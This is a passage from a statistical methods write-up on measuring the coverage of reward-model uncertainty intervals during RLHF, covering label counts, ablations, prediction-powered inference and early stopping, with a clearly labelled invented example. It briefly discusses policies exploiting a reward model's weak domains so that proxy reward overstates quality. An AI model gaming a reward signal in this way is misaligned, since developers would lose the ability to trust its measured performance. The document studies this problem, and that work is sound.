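To measure 90% coverage to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence, each checkpoint needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.03^2} \approx 384$$

independent labels. The reference policy and four checkpoints together need 1,920. The margin grows as coverage falls, and at 70% coverage it is ± 4.6 points.

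The figure of 384 labels assumes one response per prompt. With four responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between their misses, the same precision requires $1 + 3 \times 0.3 = 1.9$ times as many labels, or about 730, spread over 183 prompts. One response to each of 384 prompts is the better choice unless prompts are scarce.

Detecting a difference in policy quality can take more labels than measuring coverage. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, each policy needs about 880 ratings to give an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point difference between two policies. Using the same prompts for both policies reduces this number, because some prompts get low ratings whichever policy answers them. If the two policies' ratings on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, each policy needs about 620 ratings.

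Real differences between trained policies can be this small. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, the best of the nine trained policies had an Arena score of 1,216 and the worst had 1,172, so voters would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine scored slightly below the untrained model, though within the margin of error.

Random seeds add variation that more ratings of one policy cannot remove. Suppose policies' average ratings vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 384 ratings of one trained policy, the standard error of the training method's average rating is 0.21. Spreading the same number of ratings over five seeds reduces it to 0.12. Training the five policies takes five times the compute but no extra labels.

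Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories of prompt predicted policy quality better than its average accuracy did. They attribute this to a policy's ability to exploit any weak domain. The correlation reached 0.80, but they tried many metrics, and with only nine reward models the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.96. Coverage is therefore worth reporting by category, although six equal categories would have only 64 ratings each, giving each coverage estimate a standard error of 3.8 percentage points.

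### An invented example

This table uses invented numbers for two reward models, A and B. The developers of each claim 90% coverage, and each row has 384 ratings.

| Reward model | KL (nats) | Coverage | Ratings below the lower bound | Average overestimate | Average width | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 90% | 5% | 0.0 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| A | 5 | 88% | 10% | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
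| A | 20 | 70% | 29% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| B | 0 | 84% | 8% | 0.0 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| B | 5 | 84% | 10% | 0.2 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| B | 20 | 83% | 13% | 0.5 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

A held-out test uses only the rows at 0 nats and favours A, whose intervals have the coverage their developer claims. But the policy trained with B is better, with an average rating 0.9 points higher at 20 nats, a difference of more than eight standard errors. Both policies have an average proxy reward (the rating plus the overestimate) of 5.7, so comparing proxy rewards would not show this difference.

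As the policy moves, A's scores become much too high, but its intervals stay about the same width. B's intervals are too narrow from the start, but they widen, and its coverage hardly changes. At 5 nats, A's coverage is still statistically indistinguishable from 90%, but its overestimate of 0.5 is already clear.

These results would not prove that B's interval widths made its policy better. B's scores also have smaller errors at 20 nats, so training on them without any intervals might have produced a good policy.

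### Why tuning the penalty hides coverage

Many training methods subtract a multiple of the interval's half-width $h$ from the score, so the reward is

$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,h(x,y).$$

Developers usually try several values of $\lambda$ and keep the one that gives the best policy. This makes the scale of the intervals irrelevant to the policy. Doubling every width and halving $\lambda$ leaves every reward, and therefore the trained policy, unchanged, but it can greatly change coverage.

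If a score's error is normal, an interval with a half-width of 0.84 standard deviations has 60% coverage, and one with a half-width of 1.96 has 95%. Multiplying the narrow half-width by $\lambda = 1$ and the wide one by $\lambda = 0.43$ gives the same penalty of 0.84 standard deviations, so tuning could lead to either combination. In *RewardUQ*, the constant $\beta$ multiplies the uncertainty, so a change in $\beta$ can also cancel a change in $\lambda$.

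So if one method's intervals train a better policy than another's after tuning, it is because they are wide on the right responses relative to the rest. The comparison provides no evidence that coverage matters. UARM's formula, however, has no penalty weight to tune, so the scale of its intervals does affect the policy.

Good coverage could still save a developer from tuning the penalty weight $\lambda$, and an experiment can test whether it does. If the lower bound of a 90% interval works well with $\lambda = 1$, the developer does not need to train and evaluate a policy for each of several weights.

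### Comparisons that separate the causes

Each of these runs changes one thing about the original run, which uses the reward model's own intervals and $\lambda = 1$.

| Change | What an equally good policy would suggest |
|---|---|
| Halve or double every width, keeping $\lambda = 1$ | The scale of the intervals hardly matters in this range |
| Shuffle the widths among the responses to each prompt | The benefit doesn't depend on which responses have wide intervals |
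| Give every response the same width | The penalty brings no benefit |
| Drop the intervals and strengthen the KL penalty to reach the same final KL divergence | The intervals help no more than staying closer to the reference policy |

Rescaling the interval widths tests whether the nominal level is a good guide to how cautious training should be. For normal errors, halving the width of a 90% interval reduces its coverage to 59%, and doubling it raises coverage to 99.9%. If training with the 59% intervals produces the best policy, then 90% was too cautious for this reward model, even if the original intervals had exactly 90% coverage.

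Shuffling the interval widths keeps their average the same but removes their connection to particular responses. It also adds noise to the rewards, which can slow training. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, so if the scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 and the shuffled penalties have one of 0.5, each score's effect on the advantage shrinks by about 11%. If the shuffled run produces a better policy than training without intervals, slower learning may be the reason.

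In theory, the constant-width run is the same as ordinary training on the score, but it uses the same code as the other runs. Differences between its seeds also show how large a gap chance alone can produce.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a KL penalty in PPO worked like early stopping, and an interval penalty might do no more than that. The run with a stronger KL penalty tests this possibility. Comparing its gold or human ratings with those of the interval-penalty run at the same KL divergence shows whether the intervals improve the policy at a given distance from the initial policy or only keep it from moving as far.

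All runs use the same training settings, except for the KL penalty in the last comparison. The original run and the five variants have four checkpoints each. With 384 ratings per checkpoint and another 384 for the shared reference policy, the total is 9,600. Each checkpoint's ratings can be spread over five seeds, which makes 30 training runs. Collecting ratings only at the 5- and 20-nat checkpoints reduces the total to about 5,000.

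### Estimating policy quality from few human ratings

*Prediction-powered inference* estimates an average from a few human labels and many model predictions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) prove in *Prediction-Powered Inference* that its confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about the model, because the method uses the human labels to measure and subtract the model's average error.

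The invented table already contains an example. Suppose A's average score is 5.7 on 10,000 responses from the final policy. On the 384 responses with human ratings, its average overestimate is 1.4. The estimated average rating is therefore 5.7 − 1.4 = 4.3. In general, with $f$ the model's score, $r$ a human rating and $\omega$ a weight, the estimate is

$$\hat V = \frac{\omega}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - \omega f_i),$$

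where the $N$ responses without ratings and the $n$ with ratings are separate random samples from the same policy. The example uses $\omega = 1$.

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that with the best weight, the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{n}\left(1 - \rho^2\,\frac{N}{n+N}\right),$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the ratings and $\rho$ their correlation with the model's scores. When $N$ is much larger than $n$, the number of human labels needed falls by about $\rho^2$. A correlation of 0.6 saves about 36%. With 384 ratings, it reduces the standard error of the average from 0.077 to 0.062.

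Optimization can remove this advantage. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.9 and no longer correlate with the ratings after long training. With $\omega = 1$ the estimate is still unbiased, but its standard error rises to 0.09, which is larger than the standard error from the 384 ratings alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by estimating the best weight $\omega$ from the data, and in this case that weight would be close to zero.

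Savings from current AI judges may be modest. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human votes from Chatbot Arena 68.34% of the time. If both outcomes are equally common and the judge errs equally often in each direction, this corresponds to a correlation of 0.37 and a saving of 13%. Agreement is limited partly because people disagree with each other, and no judge can predict which person will vote next.

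To compare policies, the model needs to predict the *difference* between their ratings on each prompt. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that the proportion of human annotation saved is approximately the squared correlation between the human and automatic differences. A judge that predicts ratings well only because it recognizes difficult prompts is therefore of little use for comparing two policies on the same prompts. In tests on six machine-translation datasets, evaluating both systems on the same inputs was generally more efficient than using different inputs.

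Each checkpoint needs its own human ratings because the judge's errors can change with the policy. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that using the same correction for a judge's error rates on two models can distort the comparison between them. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With a shared correction, the estimated difference was −33 points with one judge and −22 with another, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. The judges were much worse at recognizing Gemma's wrong answers than Qwen's.

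The tuned method with separate labels for each model got the direction of the difference right but overestimated its size at 13 to 15 points, and three of its four confidence intervals missed the true value. Fiedler treats this as a warning about very poor judges, but a poor judge should not bias this method, because the method shrinks that judge's weight towards zero. The four estimates may have relied on many of the same labelled answers, in which case one unlucky sample could explain all three misses.

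Prediction-powered inference can also estimate coverage, with a model predicting whether each rating will fall inside its interval, but it will probably save few labels. This is because when the intervals are good, most misses come from an unusually harsh or generous annotator, which a model can't predict. The 384 ratings per checkpoint are therefore a sensible minimum even with a good judge.

### Stopping when coverage falls

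A developer could also collect ratings during training and stop when on-policy coverage falls too low. Suppose training stops if measured coverage is below 87%. When true coverage is exactly 90%, a checkpoint with 384 ratings falls below this threshold about 3% of the time, so over ten independent checks, roughly a quarter of runs would stop unnecessarily. Lowering the threshold to 86% reduces the share of runs stopped unnecessarily to around 6%, but a checkpoint with true coverage of 85% would then pass more than a quarter of the time.

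Coverage can be the wrong signal even without sampling error. In the invented example, the 87% rule rejects B before training starts, although B trains the better policy. The rule also lets A continue past 5 nats, where A's average rating is the highest in the table. Coverage can also fall because the policy improves more than the reward model predicts, so that ratings exceed the upper bounds.

Counting only ratings below the lower bound avoids that last problem. A rule could stop training when these reach 10% of all ratings, twice the intended share. This would stop A at 5 nats, which is about right, but it would also stop B there, at an average rating of 4.8 instead of 5.2.

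Repeated checks also affect the final measurements. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their measurement errors are independent, the one with the highest average rating will look about 0.12 points better than it is. Most prediction-powered methods also assume that earlier results don't influence which cases get labels, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out. The developer should therefore base the final report on new ratings of the chosen checkpoint.

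The main objection to a coverage-based rule is that it requires the same ratings that measure policy quality directly. Between 5 and 20 nats, the average rating of A's policy falls by 0.6 points, more than five standard errors, so a rule based on the average rating would detect the decline without the intervals. Such a rule is better if the only goal is a good policy. The case for stopping based on coverage is stronger when the developer needs valid intervals after training, for example to choose among a deployed policy's responses by their lower bounds.
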